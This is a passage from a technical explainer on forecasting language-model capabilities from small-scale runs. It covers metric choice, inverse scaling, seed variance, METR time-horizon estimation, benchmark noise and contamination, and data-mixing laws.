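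If we know the loss at which scores rise above chance, we can use a loss curve to predict how much compute a model needs to reach that threshold. Suppose the threshold is 2.00. A model would then need about 30 times the compute of the largest pilot on the invented Curve A from earlier, and about 22 times on Curve B. If the threshold is 1.90, it would need about 450 times on Curve A and 200 times on Curve B. An error of 0.1 in the threshold therefore changes the prediction much more than the choice between the two curves does. Pilots that all score at chance show only that the threshold is at a lower loss than they reached.

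### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Schaeffer recommended smoother metrics in 2023, but a later study by Schaeffer and a larger group found that these metrics do not solve the problem for multiple-choice tests. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) followed the calculation of a multiple-choice score step by step for five model families and twelve benchmarks.

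The calculation starts with the loss on the correct answer to one question. Raising e to the power of minus that loss gives the probability of the correct answer among everything the model could have written. Dividing by the combined probability of the listed answers gives the correct answer's share. Accuracy is then 1 if the correct answer has the largest share and 0 if it doesn't. An invented question with four options shows what can happen as a model grows:

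| Model | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Probabilities of the wrong answers | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.09, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.10, 0.05, 0.05 |
| Loss on the correct answer | 3.91 | 2.81 | 1.61 |
| Correct answer's share | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The loss on the correct answer falls steadily, but the medium model gets the question wrong because one wrong answer gained probability even faster. To predict accuracy, a forecaster also has to predict the probabilities of these wrong answers, which loss on general text doesn't provide.

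Schaeffer and colleagues measured how strongly each question's score correlated with training compute under different metrics. On ARC-Challenge, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the log-probability of the correct answer. Dividing the correct answer's probability by the total probability of the listed answers cut that share to about 40%. Switching to the Brier score made almost no further difference, but switching to accuracy weakened the correlations further. The Brier score can't restore them because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers.

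These correlations are for single questions, where accuracy can only be 0 or 1, so they make the score on a whole test look less predictable than it is. Averaging over questions makes the score more predictable, as the successful forecasts for MMLU and HellaSwag showed. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that averaging can't remove the whole problem, because a shift in probability between two wrong answers may change the result on one question and not on another. They suggest fitting a separate trend to every wrong answer on every question. The probabilities of right and wrong answers tend to rise together, but for a given probability of the right answer, those of the wrong ones vary by several orders of magnitude. The study did not test whether such trends extrapolate.

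### Scores that fall and then recover

Some scores get worse with scale for a reason that even larger models can overcome. For *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse, and selected 11. They identified four likely causes: models repeat memorised text instead of following instructions, imitate bad patterns in their training data, solve an easier task instead of the real one, or learn the wrong lesson from correct but misleading examples.

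Hindsight neglect, one of the winning tasks, is a case of misleading examples. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the task as judging whether a bet was worth taking, given its expected value. In all the worked examples, the good bets won and the bad ones lost. The test question then describes a good bet that lost or a bad one that won. A model that has learned from the examples to judge bets by their outcomes answers wrongly, while a model too weak to notice any pattern gets about half the questions right.

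Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) then tested the 11 tasks on PaLM, whose largest version had about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* reports that only four tasks still showed inverse scaling. On six, including hindsight neglect, scores fell and then rose again, and on one they rose throughout. When the prompt included one worked example, the remaining four became U-shaped or flat. The team suggest that medium-sized models are capable enough to perform an easier "distractor" task instead of the intended one, while large models are capable enough to ignore it. They did not test this explanation, and on several tasks the largest model was still no better than the smallest.

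These 11 tasks can't show how common inverse scaling is, because the contest selected for it. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) looked for it in ordinary benchmarks, using open models with up to 405 billion parameters. The share of problems on which larger models did worse ranged from 3.9% in the science and mathematics part of MMLU to 11.3% in BoolQ. Some of these reversals may be chance, since stronger models will happen to miss a few questions in any large set. Even so, a forecaster should expect a benchmark's average to hide some declines and not assume that a decline among the pilots will continue.

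### Jumps that depend on the random seed

Two training runs with the same settings can differ because the random seed determines the model's initial parameters and often the order of its data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small transformers of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, the runs split into one group that could handle the longer numbers and another that mostly couldn't. The split remained when they measured loss instead of accuracy. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. A developer who trains one model per size will usually miss the gradual rise and see only the switch.

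Training many large language models from scratch would have cost too much, so the team randomised the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5, a family of open models. They then trained the 0.5-billion-parameter model further on news text mixed with 10% MMLU questions, using 80 different seeds. Some runs finished near 0% on MMLU because they did not answer in the required format, while others scored 25% or more. All runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around chance or above. Training loss did not split into two groups, so even a perfect loss forecast would not have predicted which group a run would end up in. The experiment only approximates separate pretraining runs, and it concerns answer format more than knowledge.

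Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied real pretraining runs, with ten seeds for each of five Pythia sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Some of the smaller models never learned to continue a repeated sequence. All ten runs at each of 160 million and 410 million parameters did, and larger models learned it earlier on average. The ability appeared abruptly, together with new attention patterns, which control which earlier tokens a model draws on. Copying those patterns into the checkpoint just before the jump produced most of the ability there. This is good evidence of a real change inside the model, although the tasks were simple and the main results used a single prompt per task.

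When runs split into high and low scorers, a forecast of the average score can be wrong for every run. If 30% of runs would score 90% and the rest 5%, the expected score is about 30%, which no run would get. A more useful forecast gives the probability of success and the score of a successful run separately.

### Checks before making a forecast

A forecaster can start by plotting each task's scores against loss, using the prompts and validation text planned for the large model, and then predicting the largest pilot models' scores from those of the smaller ones. If the predictions are wrong, a smoother metric may show whether the pilots are making improvements too small for the official score to detect. For written answers, this metric could be the number of wrong tokens. For multiple-choice tests, it should include the probabilities of the wrong answers, and the forecaster should compare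 it with the value for giving every answer equal probability, such as 0.75 for the four-choice Brier score.

Adding more questions also helps. In the ten-token example, a model with p = 0.6 needs about 500 questions for a 95% chance of getting at least one right, and a model with p = 0.5 needs about 3,000. The final forecast still has to include the official score if users need the whole answer to be correct.

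Training several seeds at each pilot size can reveal that some runs succeed while others fail. Three seeds may not be enough. If a fifth of all runs fail, the chance that every run succeeds is 51% with three seeds and 11% with ten. Developers can afford ten seeds only for small models, but if those runs give split results, runs of any larger model near the threshold for a harder skill may do the same.

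If every pilot scores at chance, fine-tuning may bring the ability out early. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that models fine-tuned on a task begin to beat chance at a higher pretraining loss than models that only see a few examples in the prompt. More fine-tuning data moves the starting point further towards weaker models. The team described the score with a line that is flat and then rises:

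score = B + A·max(E − L, 0)

L is the pretraining loss, B is the score at chance, E is the loss at which the score starts to rise (not the floor of a loss curve here), and A is the slope after that point. The researchers fine-tuned checkpoints on different amounts of data, D, and fitted E = k·(log D)^α + C. Extending this curve to the few examples in an ordinary prompt gives the loss at which a model should start to succeed without fine-tuning.

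Snell and colleagues fitted only checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and compared the forecasts with the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. On all four tests, the predicted starting point was within 0.1 of the true loss. By holding back more checkpoints, they could predict the jump with 4.3 times less compute than it required on MMLU and 3.9 times less on GSM8K, but only about 2 times less on the other two tests. They counted a prediction as successful if it was within 0.1 of the true loss, which is a generous margin. On the invented Curve A, using four times the compute of the largest pilot lowers the loss by only 0.09, so an error of 0.1 could cancel out the whole lead.

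They also tried the method on APPS, a set of difficult programming problems, almost none of which Meta's Llama 2 models could solve. They predicted that a Llama 2 model would begin to succeed at around 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. The largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion, so they could not check the prediction. They don't know why fine-tuning changes the scale at which success begins, and they warn that the method may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills. If even the fine-tuned pilots score no better than chance, the forecaster has no starting point to extrapolate and can report only that the compute tried so far was not enough.

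## Checking for changes in how models are tested

Even if performance on a task scales smoothly, a forecast can fail because somebody changed the test. The evaluation group METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with 50% probability. In January 2026, METR raised its estimate for GPT-5 from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model was the same. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), changes like this came mainly from a revised set of tasks and random variation between runs. A forecast of 138 minutes, exactly right by the old measure, would have been 35% too low by the new one.

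### Prompts and answer extraction

Multiple-choice tests come in two common formats. In the completion format, which Bhagia and colleagues used for their main forecasts, the answer with the lowest loss counts as the model's choice. In the letter format, the prompt lists the answers and the model has to reply with A, B, C or D. The model must therefore also match an answer to its letter, a skill their small pilot models lacked. If a forecast is fitted to pilots in one format and checked against a published score in the other, it is being compared with the result of a different test, even though both tests have the same name.

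The number of worked examples in the prompt also affects scores. Each example shows the model what form the answer should take and sometimes how to find it. For PaLM, a single example ended the steady decline on the last four inverse-scaling tasks. Because examples can change the direction of a trend, a forecaster can't correct for a different number of them by adding a constant to every score.

When a model writes its own answer, a program has to find that answer in the text, for example by looking for the last number. Even a correct answer scores zero if it is in an unexpected form, which is why some of the small Qwen2.5 models did worse on MMLU than guessing. If larger models follow the format better, faulty extraction makes the curve too steep, as in this invented case:

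| | Pilot model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 30% | 50% |
| Share of correct answers the program can read | 60% | 98% |
| Reported score | 18% | 49% |

The number of correct answers grows by a factor of 1.7, but the reported score grows by a factor of 2.7. The large model has almost no extraction failures left, so extending the reported trend would predict too much improvement for its successor. A score well below chance is a clear sign of this problem, and reading a sample of failed answers will usually reveal milder cases. If the developer has saved the pilot models, it can retest them with the final prompt and extraction program, which takes far less compute than retraining them.

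### Test size and noise

A small test can make a good forecast look bad. AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, has 30 problems. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each one, its score has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so a forecast that misses by 10 points is little evidence against the curve.

Repeated attempts at the same task add less information than their number suggests, because their results are correlated. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined sets of repeated attempts by the same model at the same task in METR's data. If the attempts were independent, the standard method would predict that about 60% of these sets contain only successes or only failures. The actual share was 83%. If the correlation between attempts is ρ, n attempts are as informative as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. For example, at a hypothetical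 correlation of 0.5, eight attempts are as informative as about 1.8 independent ones.

New tasks are more useful because they can reduce the uncertainty in an estimate. METR's revision included 31 tasks that take people at least eight hours, up from 14. For Claude Opus 4.5, this lowered the upper end of the confidence interval from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimated time horizon.

*Signal and Noise* (2025), by Heineman and colleagues, gives a method for rating benchmarks by how well small models' results carry over to large ones. The method divides a benchmark's signal (how far apart it places better and worse models) by its noise (how much a model's score fluctuates between training steps). Suppose one benchmark spreads a group of models over 20 points and their scores fluctuate by 2, while another spreads them over 3 points with fluctuations of 1. The first has the higher ratio, 10 against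 3, so it is the better guide to whether the stronger of two small models will still be ahead after both are scaled up, even though its scores are noisier.

The team tested this on 30 benchmarks, using 375 open models with 60 million to 32 billion parameters. Decisions based on small models were more reliable on benchmarks with a higher signal-to-noise ratio, and scaling-law predictions had smaller errors on benchmarks with less noise. A developer choosing between two datasets should therefore look at the ratio, while one forecasting a score should pay more attention to the noise.

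Averaging scores over several checkpoints consistently helped, and removing noisy subtasks made averages over many tasks more reliable. But removing subtasks also changes what the average measures, so a forecaster should do it before seeing the large model's results. Low noise isn't enough for a good forecast. In experiments by Bhagia and colleagues, ARC-Challenge had low noise but was still forecast poorly.

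### Practice, leaked questions and ceilings

Developers know which tests their customers and competitors look at, and many now include similar exercises in pretraining. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They compared base models from before and after November 2023 with an equation of this form:

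score = r + α·max(0, log C − c) + θN

Here r is the score from guessing, C is training compute, c is the value of log C at which scores begin to rise, and α is the slope above that value. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal compute. This advantage was large on MMLU and GSM8K.

To correct for practice, the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same task-related material before testing it. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the remaining gap was no longer statistically significant. The researchers also tested the effect of question format. Newer models had no clear advantage on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag in the completion format, but an advantage appeared when the questions were rewritten in the letter format used for MMLU. Fine-tuning removed it. Because both formats require the same knowledge, this is strong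 evidence that practice explains much of the gap.

Suppose a new model has ten times the compute of an old one and scores 20 points higher, but 7 of those points come from practice. A fit that ignores practice would predict another 20 points from the next tenfold increase, although compute alone would add only 13. The correction prevents this mistake, but it requires access to the models' weights. It also measures a model's performance after practice, which may be better than what its users get.

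Contamination differs from practice in that the test's own questions or answers were in the training data. Because memorised answers don't help a model with new questions the way practice does, a tester can write new questions in the same format and see whether the score drops.

Developers can also search the training data for benchmark problems. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares the instructions for 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 problems from 12 groups of benchmarks, checking for identical passages, near-duplicates and problems that are similar in meaning. The check leaves out the reference answers, so it can find reused problems but not an answer that leaked without its question. An exercise that trains the same skill on a different problem should pass this check, though it would still count as training on the test task.

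A model can score lower on unseen questions for reasons other than contamination. Of METR's 228 tasks, 34 have public solutions. In a March analysis of its modelling choices, METR (2026) found that leaving these tasks out usually changed a model's horizon by 5–10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from about 12 hours to 7. Almost all of that drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 is generally strong at this kind of optimisation problem. METR therefore suspects that the drop shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. That explanation is plausible, but it relies partly on Anthropic's own statement.

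Once models solve nearly every problem on a test, further progress barely changes their scores. A time horizon has no maximum value, but none of the tasks in METR's suite took longer than 30 hours, so estimates for strong models have very wide confidence intervals. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, as she recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Within weeks, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra reasonably concluded that her forecast was too low, but the test couldn't show whether a model had already passed 24 hours.

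### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR times software engineers on each task and takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. If one engineer takes two hours and another takes eight, the task's human time is four hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timings and relied on an expert's judgement. Each AI model then tries each task, typically eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure.

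For each model, METR fits an S-curve that relates the probability of success, p, to the human time, t:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

The horizon h is the task length at which p is 50%, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is one hour and β is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. METR gives a task less weight if it belongs to a large family of similar tasks. It estimates the uncertainty by repeating the fit on random samples of families, tasks and attempts.

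Better results can lower a model's horizon, because one curve is fitted to tasks of all lengths. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, the model's 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on easy tasks had made the curve shallow, and without them it fell more steeply and crossed 50% earlier. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) warned that better performance on long tasks can also lower a model's 80% horizon.

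METR's formula also assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, dropped this assumption. They reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models, and the simpler of their two methods used this formula:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·f(log₂ t)

α is the ability of one AI model, β is the same for all models, and f converts human time into difficulty for AI. Under METR's assumption, f is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian used a spline, a smooth curve that can bend to fit the data, and required only that f never decreases.

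The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere, so tasks of 3 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. A small gain in ability can therefore move a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger gain, even though METR's chart shows both as tenfold increases. The new method predicted results on held-out task families better than a version of METR's method on all 12 scoring measures. Most of the improvement in prediction came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, many of them from the GPT-4 era. The curves for the strongest models barely changed.

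In their fuller model, Nguyen and Fithian also found that the abilities, after rescaling, match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's chart may therefore be a better record of general ability on this set of tasks than of task length. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth in the chart, but they point out that longer tasks could contain another flat stretch, or a steep one, and that nobody can tell from the existing tasks.

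### Why recent models are hard to measure

METR has since added longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's latest results and warns that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

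One difficulty is that the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates. This was already a problem in January, when METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks. In March, METR found that 80% of expert estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. With errors this large, the tasks that appear longest are often ones whose length METR has overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

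It can also be difficult to decide whether the model succeeded. METR added tasks that require judgement and that no program can grade. In one, models had to design AI evaluations that METR could use in its own research, and METR's staff rated the designs. Faisal reports that none was good enough to use, but that Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on a task where every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. That is a sign of progress, but METR has too few such tasks to estimate how fast it will continue.

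### Slopes and levels

On a logarithmic chart of horizon against release date, the level is the height of the line, and the slope gives the doubling time. Measurement errors can affect one much more than the other. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined how errors in METR's human times affect both. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people changed them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

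An error that multiplies every horizon by the same number doesn't change the slope. If horizons double every 131 days, a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so it shifts the forecast date for reaching a given horizon by about five months. The effect of an error in the slope grows with time. If the true doubling time is 10% longer, the forecast horizon is 1.4 times the true value after two years and twice the true value after four. Over the next year or two, uncertainty in the level therefore matters more than a 10% error in the doubling time.

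The slope is less reliable if an error affects short and long tasks differently. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger engineers, which would make those tasks look too short. If METR recorded 16-hour tasks as 8 hours but timed one-hour tasks correctly, a model family whose horizon grew from 1 to 16 hours would have doubled it four times, but the chart would show three doublings, so the measured doubling time would be a third too long.

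Changing the tasks can have a similar effect. METR's January revision lowered the estimated horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% while raising GPT-5's. As a result, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. Two years of growth at those rates would produce horizons that differ by a factor of 2.2. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

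Tasks from real work may differ even more. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used internal data from OpenAI and Google to compare 80% horizons on their employees' work with estimates based on METR's chart. The chart-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of this gap may arise because METR's 80% horizons are too high. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, considers them about ten times too high. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted, and an error in level can't explain that. Four months at one company is too little data to establish a different trend, but the slower growth does make a doubling time from METR's tasks a risky guide to progress on other kinds of work.

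A time-horizon forecast should therefore name the task suite version, the fitting method and the success rate. If the suite changes before the result is measured, someone should retest the older models on the new tasks so that the forecast and the result use the same scale. In January, METR could retest only 14 of 33 models, partly because some older ones were no longer publicly available.

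## Checking for changes in the training data

Old pilot runs become much less useful when the training data changes, because both curves used to forecast a score may have shifted. After a benchmark change, by contrast, someone can retest the old models. New data can shift the loss curve because some text is easier to predict and because models learn different things from different text. It can also shift the curve that relates loss to test scores, because the same loss may reflect different knowledge, as with the C4 and RedPajama models that Lourie, Hu and Cho compared.

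### Equal loss, different abilities

*LLMs on the Line*, by Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, tested which parts of the training setup change the relation between general loss and test performance. The team collected more than 6,000 checkpoints from public models and from its own, most of which had around 400 million parameters. For each checkpoint, it compared the loss on general text with the loss on the correct answers to test questions. Checkpoints from the same training setup fell on a smooth curve. The team then changed one part of the setup, retrained from scratch and checked whether the new checkpoints fell on the same curve.

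Changing the model's size, context length or optimiser settings made almost no difference. Changing the tokeniser usually made little difference, as did replacing Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, an architecture that carries a running summary of the text instead of using attention. Changing the pretraining data moved the curve substantially. The next table shows models of about 420 million parameters after roughly 8 billion tokens. FineWeb-Edu is a collection of educational web pages, and the version of the Pile used here excludes copyrighted material.

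| Training text | Architecture | Average loss on five general text collections | Average loss on the answers to five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |

The FineWeb-Edu and C4 models predict general text about equally well, but the FineWeb-Edu models predict test answers much better. Most of that advantage comes from MMLU and the two ARC science tests. The C4 models are slightly ahead on HellaSwag and PIQA. The Pile models have the lowest general loss, so a forecaster who applied the FineWeb-Edu curve to them would wrongly expect them to have the best test results.

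The evidence is limited because the team measured loss on the correct answers, not accuracy, and because some public models strayed from the curve even though their data matched. Those models may have strayed because they use the same embedding matrix to read tokens and to predict them. Still, the result supports using loss to compare designs when the data stays fixed. Lourie and colleagues rely on it for this purpose in *Small-Scale Experiments*, and they warn that research on the data itself probably needs other techniques.

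### Translating a loss curve to a new dataset

A developer with a full set of pilots on one dataset may not have to start again for another. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, paired models that had the same number of parameters and training tokens but different training data. Their losses followed

L₁ ≈ K·(L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁

L₀ is the loss of a model trained and tested on the old dataset, and L₁ is the loss of the paired model trained and tested on the new one. E₀ and E₁ are the loss floors for the old and new datasets. K rescales the loss above the floor, and κ changes how fast it falls, from exponent α on the old dataset to κα on the new one.

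The invented Curve A from earlier has a floor of 1.70. If K is 1.2, κ is 1.1 and the new floor is 1.40, the old excess of 0.50 at the largest pilot run becomes 1.2 × 0.50^1.1 = 0.56, which gives a loss of 1.96 instead of 2.20. At 1,000 times the compute, the translated curve predicts 1.58 instead of 1.88.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained 88 models on each of six datasets, which ranged from English web pages to pure code. K varied from 0.55 to 1.72 and κ from 0.88 to 1.13. They then trained one 3.3-billion-parameter model per dataset, with about 20 times the compute of the largest of the 88, and the translated curves extrapolated well to these larger models. The method needs few new runs. With only eight models trained on the new dataset, the translated curves had an average R² of 0.986 to 0.991 over all 88 models, almost as high as curves fitted to all 88. Curves fitted to the eight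 models alone had an R² between 0.450 and 0.975.

Forecasts of the loss on test answers were less reliable. The team used the results of a 3.3-billion-parameter model trained on the old data to predict how models of that size would do when trained on new data. The best method missed by 1.2% on HellaSwag but by 10.2% on ARC-Easy. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suspect that most failures come from poor estimates of the loss floors, which also make ordinary loss curves less accurate at long range.

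### Forecasting the effect of a mixture

Developers often keep the same sources and change only their shares. Data-mixing laws predict loss from those shares. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixing Laws*, proposed this one for a fixed model size and number of tokens:

Lᵢ = cᵢ + kᵢ·exp(tᵢ₁r₁ + tᵢ₂r₂ + … )

Lᵢ is the loss on text from source i, and r₁, r₂ and so on are the shares of each source in the training data. A negative tᵢⱼ means that source j helps the model predict source i. With two sources, one share determines the other, so the formula needs only one share, r, and simplifies to L = c + k·exp(t·r). The logarithm of L − c is a straight line in r. Ye and colleagues found such lines when they trained models of 70 and 160 million parameters on GitHub code and web pages, with code making up between 25% and 75% of the data.

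Here is how a developer could use the law, with invented numbers. Two pilots with 25% and 75% code have losses on code of 1.407 and 1.023, and the constant c is 0.80. The excess losses are 0.607 and 0.223, with natural logarithms of −0.5 and −1.5. The logarithm falls by 1 as the share rises by 0.5, so t is −2, and k works out at 1. (In practice c is unknown too, so the developer needs at least three mixtures.) Suppose the same steps for web text give the second formula:

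code loss = 0.80 + exp(−2r)

web loss = 2.50 + 0.60·exp(−2(1 − r))

| Share of code, r | 25% | 50% | 63% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on code | 1.407 | 1.168 | 1.084 | 1.023 |
| Loss on web text | 2.634 | 2.721 | 2.786 | 2.864 |
| Average | 2.020 | 1.944 | 1.935 | 1.944 |

If code and web text matter equally, the best share of code is about 63%. At that share, a little more code would lower the loss on code as much as it raised the loss on web text. The average of the two losses is nearly flat around that point, so a moderate error in the share raises it only slightly. A developer who cared more about web text would choose less code.

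Ye and colleagues fitted the mixing law to 24 mixtures of three sources and tested it on eight others. The average error was 0.037 for code and below 0.01 for books and web pages. For larger scales, they extrapolated each mixture's loss with power laws in training steps and model size, then fitted the mixing law to the predicted losses. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on the mixture they chose performed about as well as one trained for 48% more steps on the default mixture.

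Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, put scale and mixture into one formula:

L = E + 1/(C₁h₁^γ₁ + C₂h₂^γ₂ + …) + A/N^α + B/D^β

The h values are the shares, and the constants C and γ describe how much each source helps. The mixture has its own term, so the formula gives the same best mixture at every scale. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) points out that this assumes that mixtures rank in the same order for small and large models. A second version drops the assumption by letting A and B depend on the mixture.

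Shukor and colleagues fitted both versions to language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and tested them on models of 3 and 7 billion. The simpler version had an error of 0.31% on C4 but 4.45% on Wikipedia. The second version cut the Wikipedia error to 2.09% but raised the error on GitHub from 1.17% to 2.51%. At a loss of 2, an error of 4.45% is 0.09, which is more than the difference between 25% and 50% code in the invented example. The fitting runs also took about four times as much compute as the 7-billion-parameter run they were used to plan. Shukor and colleagues estimate that 10 to 20 mixtures are enough, which would reduce the compute needed, but the method is worthwhile mainly when the final run is far larger than the fitting runs.

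Other work suggests that the best mixture may change with scale. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) describes data sources as competing for a model's limited capacity, which grows with model size. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) accounts for this by letting the mixture's effect depend on model size. Its mixtures gave higher benchmark accuracy than those of earlier methods on models with up to 55 billion total parameters. A more basic problem is that existing mixing methods often set the constants in their laws inaccurately, as *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found.

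Even a correct mixing law finds the best mixture only for the text on which the developer chooses to measure loss. Shukor and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one on the mixture that minimised the average loss over its training sources and the other on the mixture that minimised the loss on OpenHermes, a small, high-quality dataset that developers use in post-training. The first model scored 32% on MMLU and the second scored 37%, so the choice of target text changed the score by five percentage points.

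### Ranking datasets with small runs

A developer choosing between two datasets needs to know which will produce the better large model, not the exact loss on either. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) measured how often small runs predict this correctly. They trained 1,050 models on 25 versions of public web and mixed corpora, using 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, three random seeds, and 100 tokens per parameter. They counted a dataset as the better of a pair if its 1-billion-parameter models had the higher average score on ten multiple-choice tests.

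Ranking the datasets by the scores of 150-million-parameter models, which each take about 2% of the target's compute, picked the better dataset in about 80% of pairs. Guessing would be right half the time. The 25 datasets form 300 pairs, so roughly 60 choices were wrong. Some of these mistakes probably mattered little, because the measure gives a choice between two nearly equal datasets the same weight as any other.

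Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of extrapolating scaling laws, and none made better decisions for the same compute than ranking the datasets at one size. This is surprising because extrapolated curves can cross, which lets them predict that a dataset will fall behind at a larger size, and a ranking at one size can't predict that. The trends in the experiment did cross often, although noise made real crossings hard to identify. Errors in extrapolating the curves probably cancelled out the benefit of predicting crossings.

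How well small models predicted the ranking depended heavily on the test. They were a good guide to ARC-Easy, while predictions for HellaSwag needed much more compute. On Social IQa, prediction was difficult at every size. On BoolQ, the predicted ranking was no better than guessing until the team used partly trained versions of the target models. Replacing accuracy with the probability of the correct answer raised the success rate from near chance to about 80% on two programming tests, but did not help on two mathematics tests. Magnusson and colleagues tested models only up to 1 billion parameters, so a frontier developer can't infer from the 80% figure how often a ranking will hold when compute increases by several orders of magnitude.

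### How much progress has come from data

These choices add up over the years. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined open model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public corpora from the same years. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The corpora range from OpenWebText, which has about 9 billion tokens of pages linked from Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, which is much larger and more carefully filtered. Because the training data varied, they compared the models by their average score on ten fairly easy tests instead of by loss.

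At 10^19 FLOP, the improvement in data had the same effect as using 12.0 times as much compute, and the improvement in models had the same effect as using 3.7 times as much. Spread over six years, these gains come to about 1.5 times a year from data and 1.2 times a year from models. The two gains were largely independent, because simply adding a data effect to a model effect explained 88% of the variation in scores. A scaling law fitted to one corpus leaves out the data gain, while extrapolating a trend by release date includes it and assumes it will continue.

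The ratio may be quite different at the frontier, where training runs use around 10^26 FLOP, ten million times the 10^19 used in the experiment. Patel and Han suggest that filtering helps small models most, because they have little capacity to waste on poor text, while large models can absorb more of both good and poor text. They also note that much research on models has made bigger runs possible, a benefit that an experiment with small runs can't measure. Part of the 12-fold gain may also be specific to tests like the ones in the experiment, because UltraFineWeb's developers trained a classifier to select text that improves model performance. The result is good evidence that data mattered a great deal for small models on basic questions, but it does not show how much of GPT-4's or Claude's progress came from data.

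### Repeated data

A larger run may need more good text than exists, in which case the developer has to use some of it more than once. The compute formula counts every pass, but a repeated token teaches the model less than a fresh one. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to measure the difference. They replaced the number of tokens D in the Chinchilla formula with an effective number:

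D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − exp(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant estimated at about 15. D′ never exceeds about 16 times U, however many times the data is repeated.

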